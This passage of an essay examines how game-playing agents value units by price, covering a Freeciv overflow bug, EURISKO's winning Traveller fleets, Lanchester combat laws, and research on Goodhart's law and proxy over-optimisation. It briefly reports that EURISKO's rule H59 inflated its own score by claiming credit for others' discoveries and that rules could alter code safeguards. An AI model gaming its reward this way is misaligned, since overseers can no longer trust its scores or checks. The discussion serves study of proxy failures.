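This proxy was miscomputed, which is a different fault from choosing a bad one. Anyone can find a miscomputed proxy by checking the program's answer against its own formula, but finding a badly chosen one requires knowing what wins games. Fixing the overflow makes the agent compute its formula correctly, but the formula still counts only shields. The two faults can look the same from outside, because in both cases the agent ignores a target that a good player would attack. The AI is described in the ticket's title only as "likely weakened",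 and mortmann did not measure how many games the AI lost because of the error.

### EURISKO's fleets

The most famous story of a program that exploited a strategy game comes from two tournaments in 1981 and 1982. Entrants designed fleets for the science-fiction game *Traveller* under the Trillion Credit Squadron rules, which gave each an imaginary budget of a trillion credits, so price limited what they could build. *EURISKO* (1983), by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat, describes how his program of the same name designed the winning fleet in both years. Lenat had built the program to discover new rules of thumb, including rules for finding further rules. It was not strictly a hand-designed agent, because it changed many of its own rules as it ran.

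Lenat gave EURISKO 146 concepts from the game and a sensible starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had concluded from their own mathematical model that about twenty giant ships were best, and most entrants built similar fleets. EURISKO changed the fleet, simulated battles between the versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) puts the number of battles at about 10,000. This is far more optimisation pressure than a person could apply by playing, since most tournament battles took two to four hours.

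The 1981 fleet had 96 ships. Of these, 75 belonged to one slow, heavily armoured type with many small missile weapons. In a typical battle, the numbers went like this:

| | EURISKO's ships | Opponent's ships |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 96 | 20 |
| After one exchange of fire | 81 | 15 |
| After two | 70 | 11 |
| After four | 46 | 1 |

EURISKO lost 15 ships in the first exchange and destroyed 5, but price was a better guide than ship counts to which side was ahead. A listing by collins355 in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981* puts EURISKO's main type of ship at about 13 billion credits. If the opponent spread the budget evenly over twenty ships, each cost 50 billion. On those figures, EURISKO lost about 195 billion credits' worth of ships and destroyed 250 billion credits' worth.

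Price also misled the other players about what to buy. EURISKO's simulations showed that enough armour made a ship immune to energy guns, so the program gradually cut its rating for them from 500 to 100. The guns still cost the same. A price cannot reflect this loss of value, because a gun's worth depends on what the enemy has bought.

EURISKO also found loopholes in the rules. When a ship's crew took a hit, the rules reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit did not affect how well they fought. In one simulation, a tiny, fast lifeboat survived because nothing could hit it, so EURISKO added a similar ship to its fleet. In the final, Lenat pointed out to the opponent that this ship could hold the front alone while the rest of the fleet withdrew for repairs as often as necessary,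 and the opponent surrendered without fighting.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and among other things banned repairs during battle. By Johnson's account, they announced the final version only about a week before the tournament. Many of EURISKO's old designs were now illegal or useless, but its general rule of choosing nearly extreme designs still worked. The new fleet consisted mostly of very fast ships with no armour, and it won again. As with Wesnoth's special rule, the changes had left another loophole open. According to Johnson, the organisers then said they would end the tournaments if Lenat entered and won in 1983, and he stayed away.

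Lenat's goal was to win the tournament and his fleets won it, so for him this was not a proxy failure. It was a failure for the organisers if they meant the rules to represent believable naval warfare. Lenat wrote that most of the discoveries had no bearing on real ships. Players still disagree about how much of this was fair. In a discussion Pete started in *CT Only*, one player argued that the fleet broke the spirit of the rules by relying on fuel tanks that ships could drop, while another quoted the 1981 rules to show that it obeyed them. Pete accepts the main fleet but considers the lifeboat tactic clearly unfair.

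EURISKO also produced a proxy failure by Lenat's own standards. The program gave its rules a score called Worth, with a maximum of 1,000. One new rule, H59, quickly reached 999. Lenat found that H59 waited for other rules to make valuable discoveries and then added its own name to the list of discoverers, which is a very simple form of reward hacking. The rules could alter any safeguard written in the ordinary code, so Lenat moved a small part of the program to a place where they could not change it.

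Many retellings give the program too much credit. Lenat reviewed its results after every twelve hours or so of running, deleting rules that seemed wrong and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. The runner-up in 1981 had entered a similar, less extreme fleet, so the main idea did not require EURISKO. In *How David Beats Goliath*, Gladwell (2009) quotes Lenat as saying the first fleet had "absolutely no defense". This fits the second fleet better and contradicts the 1983 paper, which describes heavy armour on the first. The paper is the better source because it is closer to the events and much more detailed. Outsiders had little chance to check it because nobody released the code until Lenat's death in 2023, according to LessWrong.

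### Which failures people write down

tomm started a thread because an agent had left one unit alone until turn 104, which is funny and easy to show in a screenshot. Nobody posts a picture of the turn on which the same rule stopped an agent from promoting a dangerous enemy. An agent that makes this mistake in one game out of ten and an agent that makes it in one out of ten thousand could both have inspired the same thread. One player said there that they had reported the problem years earlier, and thought its overall effect was small to none.

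Reports can also miss common failures. An agent that ignores a rich target because of an overflow just looks cautious, and mortmann needed the actual numbers to find the error. If an agent loses slightly too much in every battle because its prices are slightly wrong, players may think it is weak.

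## When a price can measure fighting strength: the mathematics

An agent that adds up prices assumes that an army's strength is the sum of its units' strengths. In Wesnoth's army ratio, ten healthy spearmen count exactly ten times as much as one, regardless of which units fight beside them or against them. If strength does add up this way, a designer only has to find the right price for each unit, but otherwise no list of prices can be right.

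Mathematical models of combat offer a way to check whether a unit's price measures its fighting strength. Slavík and Švígler (2026), in *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields*, trace the earliest models to the First World War, when the English engineer Frederick Lanchester and M. Osipov developed equations for a battle between two forces. Two laws are named after Lanchester, and they imply different prices for a unit.

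### The square law and the linear law

Suppose that R red units fight G green units. One red unit destroys r green units per unit of time, and one green unit destroys g red ones. If every unit can fire at the enemy throughout the battle, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting:

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

Dividing one equation by the other removes time, and integrating the result shows that

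rR² − gG² = constant

This is the square law. The difference between rR² and gG² stays constant during the fight, so the side that starts with the larger value wins. The number of units is squared because each extra unit adds its own fire and also absorbs some of the enemy's fire.

*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) gives an example in which red has twice as many units as green, but each green unit is three times as effective. Red's strength is 1 × 2² = 4 and green's is 3 × 1² = 3, so red wins. If green can fight red's two halves one after the other, each half has a strength of 1, so green's strength falls from 3 to 2 and then to 1, and green wins with nearly 60% of its units left.

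The linear law applies when a soldier can fight only one opponent at a time, as with swords, and the rest have to wait for a turn. Its equations are

dR/dt = −gRG and dG/dt = −rRG

and the quantity that stays constant is rR − gG. In MacKay's example red now has a strength of 2 against green's 3, so green wins without dividing the reds. The same law covers unaimed fire, such as shelling an area, because a larger force gives the shells more to hit. Stanescu, Barriga and Buro (2015), in *Using Lanchester Attrition Laws for Combat Prediction in StarCraft*, adapted both laws to a science-fiction strategy game. They point out that range isn't what separates the two. What counts is how quickly a unit can engage its next target, and a swordsman usually has to walk to it.

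*A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) shows that a modest increase in numbers can make up for poor fighting ability under the square law but not under the linear law. To match units four times as good, an army needs twice as many units under the square law and four times as many under the linear law.

### Deriving a fair price

One reasonable test of fairness is whether two armies bought with the same budget destroy each other completely. The blog post *lanchesters laws and attrition modeling* (2010) uses this test to balance games.

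Let a unit do d damage per second, have h hit points and cost c. A budget B then buys N = B/c of them. A red unit kills greens at a rate equal to its own damage divided by a green unit's hit points, so r = d(red) ÷ h(green), and likewise g = d(green) ÷ h(red). Putting these into the square law and multiplying through by both sides' hit points gives each army a strength that depends only on its own units:

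strength = dh × N² = dh × B² ÷ c²

The budgets are equal, so the armies tie only if dh ÷ c² is the same for both. The price must therefore be proportional to √(dh). Under the linear law the same steps give

strength = dh × N = dh × B ÷ c

and the price must be proportional to dh itself.

For example, unit P has d = h = 1 and costs 10 gold. Unit Q has d = h = 2, so its dh is 4. A budget of 100 buys ten of P, and the number of Q depends on the price:

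| Price of Q | Number of Q for 100 gold | Strength under the square law, P against Q | Strength under the linear law, P against Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100 against 100 | 10 against 20 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 100 against 25 | 10 against 10 |

At 20 gold, Q is fairly priced if everyone can shoot at once. In a narrow pass where units fight one at a time, the same five Qs beat the ten Ps and half of them survive. Raising the price to 40 makes the fight in the pass even, but on open ground the Ps then win with about 87% of their units left. No single price is right for both kinds of terrain, which can easily appear on the same map.

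A designer could choose an exponent between 1 and 2. Stanescu and colleagues used an adjustable exponent n, and found that about 1.56 worked best for StarCraft if they had to use one value for every battle. With that exponent, the fair price is proportional to dh to the power 1/n, so Q should cost about 24 gold. This price is a compromise between different kinds of fight, and it may be wrong for most of them.

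The right exponent can also depend on army size. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) describes a family of equations that follows the square law when forces are small and the linear law when they are large. In a game with these equations, Q's fair price would rise from 20 towards 40 as the armies grew. MacKay adds that a small, technologically superior force surrounded by targets may fight a linear-law battle even with aimed fire, at least early on. The fair price can therefore change during a single battle.

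### How two games score their units

Relic Entertainment's designers started from the square-law price when setting unit costs in *Company of Heroes 2*, according to *Balancing Multiplayer Games* (Qumsieh, 2015). They multiply a unit's average damage by its effective health and take the square root. They then divide the result by the same figure for a standard infantry unit and multiply by 240 to get a projected cost. When Qumsieh doubled the damage of one type of soldier in the spreadsheet, the soldier's value rose 41%, from 68 to 96.2, because the square root of 2 is about 1.41.

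The designers then adjust the costs through playtesting. They found that units built for close quarters were 25% less efficient than expected for their cost. Qumsieh doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that these units come under fire while they walk into range, which a formula based on damage and health doesn't account for.

The strategy game *Civilization IV* gives each unit a fixed "power" score, which its AI uses as one factor in deciding whether to go to war. The AI adds up these scores as it would add up prices, though they aren't prices. In *Power -- a poor approximation*, posted in a forum thread for people modifying the AI, Yakk complained that the score rises roughly in line with a unit's Combat rating, while the unit's real strength rises faster. A higher rating raises both the chance of hitting and the damage of each hit, so Yakk reckoned that one unit of strength 20 was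 worth about four of strength 10. With linear scores, an AI with many obsolete units could rate itself above an advanced neighbour that would easily defeat it.

The linear law predicts this. *Civilization IV* resolves battles as a series of duels, and doubling the Combat rating has roughly the same effect as doubling both d and h, so a unit's worth should go up fourfold. If all the units fought at once, the square law would apply, and the game's linear scores would have been about right.

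However, a wounded unit in this game also fights less well, which makes it harder for one strong unit to beat several weak ones in a row. Yakk therefore proposed the power 1.5 instead of 2. That changes the scores of Riflemen and Infantry from 10 and 16 to 31 and 64, so one Infantry counts as about two Riflemen. Other modders agreed on the rules of combat but worked through sequences of duels and arrived at powers between about 1.1 and 1.3. If Q has twice P's Combat rating, its fair price is about 28 gold by Yakk's estimate and 21 to 25 by the others'.

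One modder defended the original scores, arguing that an outdated army has more potential than its present strength because players can upgrade old units. Yakk replied that upgrading a whole army is expensive. Yakk then changed the AI and saw larger armies conquering more territory, but had also changed several other rules, so this doesn't show how much the new scores contributed.

### Mixed armies and the choice of target

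The derivation so far assumes that each army consists of a single type of unit. Suppose an archer has d = 1 and h = 1 and costs 10 gold, while a mage has d = 4 and h = 1 and costs 20. Both prices are exactly right under the square law, so twelve archers tie with six mages at 120 gold a side. The same 120 gold also buys four of each. The number of enemy archers needed to fight this mixed army to a draw depends on whom they shoot:

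| Enemy archers' targets | Archers needed for a draw | Their price |
|---|---|---|
| Mages first | 10.6 | 106 gold |
| Everyone, in proportion to numbers | 12.6 | 126 gold |
| Archers first | 14.4 | 144 gold |

Adding up prices gives 120 gold in every case. The mixed army does well when the enemy wastes shots on archers while the mages keep firing, and badly when the enemy kills the mages early. When the enemy spreads its fire over everyone, MacKay shows that the army's strength is its average effectiveness times the square of its total number of units. Lanchester's formula for mixed forces, which MacKay notes was wrong, amounted to adding up square-law prices, so it would also have given 120 gold here.

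An agent therefore gains a lot by shooting at the right units. Furtak and Buro (2010), in *On the Complexity of Two-Player Attrition Games Played on Graphs*, prove that a single unit facing several enemies takes the least damage if it attacks them in order of attack divided by hit points, highest first. They prove this by showing that swapping any two neighbouring targets that are out of order never increases the damage taken.

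Suppose the enemies are a mage and a guard with d = 1 and h = 9, whose square-law price is 30. The agent's unit does 1 damage per second. If it kills the mage first, it takes 4 damage from the mage and 10 from the guard, for a total of 14. If it kills the more expensive guard first, it takes 9 from the guard and 40 from the mage, for a total of 49. The unit therefore takes three and a half times as much damage when it attacks in order of price, even though the prices are fair.

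The agent can fix this by dividing each price by the target's hit points, which accounts for the time needed to kill it. The mage then scores 20 and the guard 3.3. With square-law prices, this always produces the best order in this simple setting, because √(dh) ÷ h equals √(d/h), which ranks targets exactly as d/h does. With linear-law prices, the same division leaves only d, so the agent ignores how long a tough unit takes to kill.

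Beyond the simple setting, when both sides have several units and each can reach only certain enemies, Furtak and Buro prove that deciding whether one side can force a win is PSPACE-hard. Computer scientists expect no fast general method for such problems, so a designer has little hope of finding a short formula that always works.

### What no number for a single unit can hold

Many games give units counters, which are other units that beat them cheaply. The trade publication Game Developer compares this design to rock, paper, scissors and names *Age of Empires* among the games that use it. If spearmen beat cavalry, cavalry beat archers and archers beat spearmen at equal cost, then no single number can rank them, because each type would need a higher score than the one it beats. An equal price for all three is fair against an even mixture, but a spearman is worth more than that price against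 an army of cavalry and less against an army of archers.

Military analysts met the same problem when they scored real weapons. In the RAND report *Cutting Some Trees to See the Forest*, Hillestad and Juncosa (1993) worked out when a single total can reproduce the results of a detailed square-law model. They found that the scores must depend on the opponent, and that even grouping similar weapons gives consistent results only under certain restrictions.

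They illustrate the danger with a dispute over aircraft in the arms-control talks of the late 1980s. Suppose an attacker has 150 points of ground forces and a defender 100, a ratio of 1.5. If each side's aircraft destroy 30 points of the other's ground forces, the ratio becomes 120 ÷ 70, or about 1.7, and the aircraft seem to help the attacker. If an analyst instead adds 30 points to each side for its aircraft's firepower, the ratio becomes 180 ÷ 130, or about 1.4, and the same aircraft seem to help the defender.

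Some units are useful mainly because of what they do for others. Stanescu and colleagues say their model handles medics, who heal infantry, badly. A medic who never attacks has d = 0, so both formulas give a fair price of zero. In *Game Design/Balance trap*, a thread on a forum for the Spring game engine, one developer concludes that hidden costs and differences in role make equal-spending tests useless. That conclusion is too strong for two similar infantry units, but it is reasonable for a medic or a scout.

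A price also leaves out a unit's position, as with the scout that blocked the route to the enemy leader, and the special worth of a leader whose death ends the game. Timing matters too. Davis (1995), in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rules in Ground Combat*, starts from small battles that obey the square law. Whether any such law holds for the larger campaign depends on how quickly commanders can get information, make decisions and move their forces, compared with how long a breakthrough takes.

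### Price and marginal value

Economists distinguish the price of a good from its marginal value, which is what one more of it is worth to a particular buyer in a particular situation. A shop charges everyone the same for an umbrella, but the umbrella is worth much less to someone who already has one. A sensible buyer keeps buying as long as the marginal value is above the price. A purchase therefore shows only that the buyer, at that moment, expected the unit to be worth at least its price.

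Slavík and Švígler's formulas for the square law make it possible to calculate the marginal value of a soldier. Suppose the enemy has ten P units and the agent sends its own P units, at 10 gold each, to fight them to the end:

| Unit added | Extra enemies killed | Extra survivors on the agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.05 | 0 |
| 5th | 0.5 | 0 |
| 9th | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10th | 4.4 | 0 |
| 11th | 0 | 4.6 |
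| 12th | 0 | 2.1 |

The tenth unit adds almost ninety times as many kills as the first for the same price. The eleventh adds none, but it turns mutual destruction into a victory with four or five survivors. A fixed price of 10 gold can't match all these values, even though every unit in the battle is identical and the price is fair.

The agent's goal matters as well. Suppose the agent has nine P units, and the enemy has ten in one place and two in another. If the agent wants to destroy as much enemy gold as possible, it should send all nine against the ten. All nine die, but they kill 5.6 units, worth 56 gold. If it sends three against the two and six against the ten, it destroys only 40 gold but wins the smaller battle with about two survivors. Slavík and Švígler point out that an agent maximising enemy losses can fail to win any battle when it could have won one. If the two enemy units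 are holding the town that decides the game, such an agent makes the wrong choice even with the right prices and the right model of combat.

### When an average is good enough

A fair price is best understood as an average over the battles people play. Players help keep it accurate. Qumsieh reports that players of *Company of Heroes 2* noticed even slight differences in cost efficiency and changed what they built. Those changes show designers where a price is off. But the average holds only for similar games. Hillestad and Juncosa make this point about the Cold War, when analysts could assume one opponent and one region, and scores suited to that war were a poor guide to others.

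*Aggregated Combat Models* (Caldwell, Hartman and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar compromise in military simulations. A model of a tank battalion may record the average ammunition per tank but not which tanks have nearly run out. The average is good enough for estimating how long the battalion can fight, but it doesn't help decide which tank to send forward.

Prices likewise work better for judging whole armies than for choosing single targets. If each unit's worth typically differs from its price by 50%, in either direction at random, the total for 25 equally priced units is typically off by only 10%, because most of the errors cancel. An agent choosing one target still faces the typical 50% error. Errors also don't cancel when they all point the same way. If a designer sets square-law prices and most of the fighting takes place in narrow passes, the agent undervalues every Q on the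 map, and counting more of them doesn't reduce the percentage error.

Adding up prices may still be accurate enough for a weak agent. In the mixed-army example, it was wrong by at most about a sixth, which would rarely change a choice between targets worth 15 and 40 gold. An agent that also misjudges which attacks will succeed, or leaves its leader exposed, probably loses more games because of those faults than because of errors in its prices.

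## What optimisation does to an imperfect measure

A price that is right on average is still too high for some targets and too low for others. An agent that always picks the target with the highest score will therefore tend to pick targets whose scores are too high. How much this matters depends on how many options the agent compares, how large the errors can be, and what the score leaves out. Theorists have worked out several of these cases exactly, but most had powerful learning systems in mind. Their assumptions need checking for much weaker agents, such as a hand-designed one that scores about 30 moves a turn and plays the one with the highest score.

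### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a goal and its proxy. They often occur together.

Regressional failure happens because selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. An agent that buys whichever unit its formula rates highest will tend to buy overrated units. Some of this is unavoidable with any inexact measure.

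In extremal failure, the highest scores come from situations unlike those in which the designer checked the proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to extrapolating beyond the data. The proxy may be a simplification that works only within a certain range, so prices tested with ten units a side may be badly wrong for an agent that buys forty. Or the situation itself may change at some point. Each catapult may be worth its price as long as there are infantry to protect it, but almost nothing without them.

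Causal failure occurs when a proxy is correlated with a goal but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of written answers, where longer ones may be better only because informative answers tend to be long. Choosing answers for their length then adds words without improving quality. In a strategy game, players with expensive armies may usually win partly because they hold many villages, which pay for the armies. An agent can keep its army's total price high by leaving its knights at home, where nobody can kill them, but this doesn't gain it any villages.

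Adversarial failure requires someone else with different goals, such as the opponent who leaves a knight out as bait. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from the "cobra effect", in which the person using the measure creates the problem by paying others to raise the measure. In a strategy game, nobody has to pay the opponent, who already wants the agent to lose.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and that any definition of Goodhart's law that includes regressional failure covers an enormous range of cases. The second objection is a good one, because although regressional failure makes a measure less useful than it looks, an agent can still do much better with it than without it.

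### The best of a hundred options

Suppose each option's proxy score is its true value plus an independent error. The value and the error each follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because they vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any given score. An option that scores 3 is therefore worth 1.5 on average.

If an agent compares 100 such options, the best score is about 3.55 on average, and the option behind it is worth about 1.77. The agent gets only half of what the score indicated. But a random choice would have been worth 0, so selection has still helped a great deal. The same calculation works for any number of options:

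| Options compared | Best proxy score | True value of that option | Value of the truly best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.89 | 1.44 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The disappointment grows with the number of options, but so does the value of the option chosen. In every row, the agent gets about 71% of the value it would have got with a perfect measure. If its errors behave like this, an agent that compares 30 moves would do better by comparing a million.

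Decision analysts call the disappointment the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. *Optimizer's curse*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their simplest example. Three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. No estimate is biased, yet the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced errors in some of the paper's other figures to a mistake in the simulation, but the disappointment was still smaller when the true values were further apart.

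Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average, by more when the estimate is less reliable. This Bayesian method combines the estimate with what was already known about such options. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a similar paper appeared a year later and also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the typical spread of true values from the options themselves.

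If all the scores are equally unreliable, this correction doesn't change which option comes first. In the example with 100 options it halves every score, and the agent makes the same choice with more realistic expectations. The correction changes decisions in two situations:

- **Some scores are less reliable than others.** Suppose that infantry scores have an error variance of 1 and scout scores have an error variance of 3, while true values have a variance of 1 and an average of 0. An infantry target that scores 3 is worth 3 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.5 on average. A scout that scores 4 is worth 4 × 1/(1 + 3) = 1, so the agent should attack the infantry.
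- **The agent can also do nothing.** Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 and the average attack is worth −1, with the same spreads as before. An attack that scores 0.5 is then worth −1 + 1.5/2 = −0.25 on average. An agent that makes every attack with a score above zero would make this one and lose by it.

Unit prices may not suffer from the curse in quite this way. The calculation so far treats the score as the true value plus an error. But a fair price is an average over many battles, and a unit's true value varies around that price depending on the situation. If 40-gold units are worth 40 gold on average, an agent that picks a 40-gold target gets 40 gold's worth on average.

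Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive a formula that covers both cases. Let a be the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error (the score minus the true value), and c their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together. With normal distributions, the average value of options that score above a high threshold m is approximately

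(a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c) × m

With independent errors, a = b = 1 and c = 0, so the fraction is 1/2. If the true value is instead the price plus an independent effect of the situation, each with a variance of 1, then a = 2, b = 1 and c = −1, so the fraction is 1 and the disappointment disappears.

The agent still misses better targets. With 30 targets of this kind, the one with the highest price is worth 2.04 on average and the best one 2.89, so the agent gets 71% of the value it could have had, as before. The target it picks is worth its price on average only if the units within reach are a fair sample of their type. If an opponent leaves knights within reach only when losing them does no harm, every available knight is worth less than its price.

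### When selection stops helping

Selection kept helping in the table because very large errors were extremely rare. Suppose instead that one option in a thousand has an enormous error in its favour, and that these errors vary so much in size that the largest one wins regardless of the option's true value. A programming fault could do this. The overflow in Freeciv's attack formula made very good targets look very bad, and the same kind of fault could make a very bad target look good. Everything else is as before:

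| Options compared | Chance that at least one has an enormous error | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 30 | 3% | 1.40 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 0.00 |

The fault hardly affects an agent that compares 30 moves, whose choices are worth 1.40 instead of 1.44. With 10,000 options, the formula is no better than choosing at random. Comparing more options improves the agent's choices up to somewhere between 100 and 200 options, then makes them worse.

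Mathematicians describe such errors by the tail of their distribution, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. A normal distribution has a light tail. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. One example is a power law, in which doubling the size of an error always divides its frequency by about the same factor.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how the correlation between score and true value among the highest-scoring options changes as selection becomes stricter. They call the result a weak Goodhart's law if the correlation falls to about zero, so that a higher score no longer indicates a better option. They call it a strong Goodhart's law if the correlation becomes negative, so that a higher score among the selected options indicates a worse one.

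The sign of the correlation depends on how far options overshoot the threshold. If the threshold is 12, an option worth 0 needs an error of at least 12 to pass, and an option worth 1 needs an error of at least 11. Under one power law, errors above any level are on average a third larger than that level. The worthless option's error, and so its total score, then averages 16. The better option's error averages 14.67, for a total of 15.67. The worse option scores higher on average, so the correlation is negative.

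With an exponential distribution, the average overshoot is the same whatever level the error has to reach, so both options score the same and the correlation is zero. With a normal distribution, the overshoot shrinks as the required error grows, so the better option scores higher. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results for each case:

| Distribution of the error | Distribution of the true value | Correlation among the top options | Average true value as selection tightens |
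|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Positive, falling slowly towards zero | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | Even spread between 0 and 1 | Zero beyond a certain point | Rises, then stays level |
| Power law | Even spread between 0 and 1 | Becomes negative, then returns to zero | Rises, then falls back to the ordinary average |

The first row shows why correlation alone is a poor test. In the example with 100 options, the correlation between score and value is 0.71 over all options, 0.30 among the top 1% and 0.19 among the top millionth. But the average value rises across the same groups, from 0 to 1.88 to 3.50. The correlation falls mainly because the selected options have almost the same score. Majka and El-Mhamdi therefore add a "benign" category for cases where the correlation vanishes but the goal still reaches its maximum. They reserve "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its minimum.

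El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a limit on how selective to be when errors follow a power law and true values are bounded. They suggest keeping at least the top 49% of options when the correlation between score and value is 0.9, and at least the top 14% when it is 0.99. An agent that picks the best of 30 moves keeps the top 3%, so by this rule it would need a correlation above 0.999. But they extrapolate the rule from a result for very small errors, and at a correlation of 0.9 the errors are fairly large. The limit also marks roughly where further selection stops helping, not where the choice becomes worse than random.

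When true values also follow a power law, the outcome depends on whether they or the errors have the heavier tail. If the true values do, the correlation approaches 1 and selection works extremely well. If the errors do, the correlation eventually becomes negative, but this can require very strong selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations, harm appeared only among about the top one in four million options, which is far more selective than an agent choosing from 30.

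### What large errors require

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about keeping only options whose score exceeds a threshold, when the score's error is independent of the true value. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, the average value of the selected options returns to that of a random option as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

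When the error is heavy-tailed, almost all the options that pass a very high threshold have an ordinary true value and a huge error. The required error is so large that a slightly better value hardly changes the chance of passing, so the threshold does not favour better options. Some options pass with a moderately large value and a moderately large error, or with a huge value, but their share becomes negligible as the threshold rises. When the error is very light-tailed, a slightly better value makes the required error far more likely, so the threshold strongly favours better options.

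Kwa and colleagues call the first outcome "catastrophic", but they mean only that optimisation achieves nothing. If the errors are independent, selection can't make the average value worse than that of a random choice, because for any given size of error, the threshold removes only the least valuable options.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Kwa and colleagues give an example with light-tailed, unbiased errors in which selection still achieves nothing. True values follow a normal distribution, and the proxy measures every option exactly except those worth between −1 and 1, where the error has a standard deviation of 2. At a high enough threshold, almost all the selected options are mediocre ones with large positive errors. A game has the same problem if its designer has priced ordinary units much less accurately than exceptional ones.

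When errors depend on the true value, selection can also do worse than chance. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value, yet optimising the score makes the goal infinitely bad. The errors have the heaviest tails where the goal is worst, so the most extreme scores come from the worst options. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a case where large errors go with low true values, and the goal falls to its minimum. In their case, surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter.

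El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the program shows. The measure underestimated this drift but had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. Of the 100,000 settings they tried, the best scored 56,539 on the goal, while the setting that scored highest on the measure scored only 986, less than 2% as much. This is a toy model, but it shows that a correlation of 0.8 does not guarantee that the option with the highest score on the measure will do well on the goal.

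If a hand-designed agent values units at prices from 10 to 60 gold, no price can overrate a single target by more than 60 gold. Kwa and colleagues note that errors over a finite set of options can't be strictly heavy-tailed, though they can behave that way if some are large enough. An agent can make errors much larger than 60 gold if it adds up the prices of many targets over a long plan or multiplies prices by poor estimates of its odds.

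A move's true value can be far more extreme than any price. The scout in the first example was worth much more than its 15 gold. An agent that leaves its own leader exposed risks much more than 60 gold, but a formula that counts only enemy losses may still rate the move as ordinary or good. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest informally that the harm from over-optimising such a measure may depend mainly on whether disasters or triumphs have the heavier tail. This counts against price-based agents in many strategy games, where a player can lose everything in one bad turn but can rarely win in one good turn.

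### Goals left out of the proxy

So far the proxy has measured the whole goal with some error. A sum of prices also leaves out whole parts of the goal, such as the leader's safety. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when this must end badly. They assume that:

- a person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better
- more of any attribute also uses up a limited resource
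- the agent's proxy increases with some of these attributes and ignores at least one
- the agent keeps improving the proxy until it can go no further.

An invented example shows the mechanism. A player has 100 gold's worth of troops and divides them between attacking and guarding the leader. The position is worth the square root of the gold in attack plus the square root of the gold on guard, so each extra unit helps less than the one before. The agent's proxy counts only the attack:

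| Gold in attack (the proxy) | Gold on guard | Value of the position |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

At first the agent improves the position by moving guards to the attack, because it started with too many guards. After the halfway point every transfer makes the position worse, and it ends up much worse than it began. The agent keeps going because moving a guard to the attack raises the proxy as long as any guard remains. The same argument proves Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, that if the agent settles anywhere, every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

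That minimum may be tolerable, as a value of 10 might be here. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which it isn't. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Fully optimising any such proxy then eventually takes the person's utility below any chosen level. The proof starts from the highest proxy score the agent can reach while keeping the person's utility at or above that level. The agent can still raise the score by giving up a little more of the omitted attribute to gain a little of one that the proxy counts. The state with the highest proxy score overall therefore has a utility below the chosen level.

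The resource assumption fits strategy games fairly well, since a unit can't be in two places at once. But a knight that attacks from the space beside its leader also guards the leader, so the agent can sometimes improve attack and defence together. The harm in a game is also limited, because the chance of winning can't fall below zero.

A weak agent can fail this way without a large search. If it moves 10 gold worth of troops from guard to attack each turn, an 80-gold guard is gone after eight turns, even if the agent compares only a few moves at a time. Many small choices in the same direction add up to strong optimisation pressure. Searching further ahead might even help, if the search revealed that the agent was about to lose its leader and the agent's formula counted that loss.

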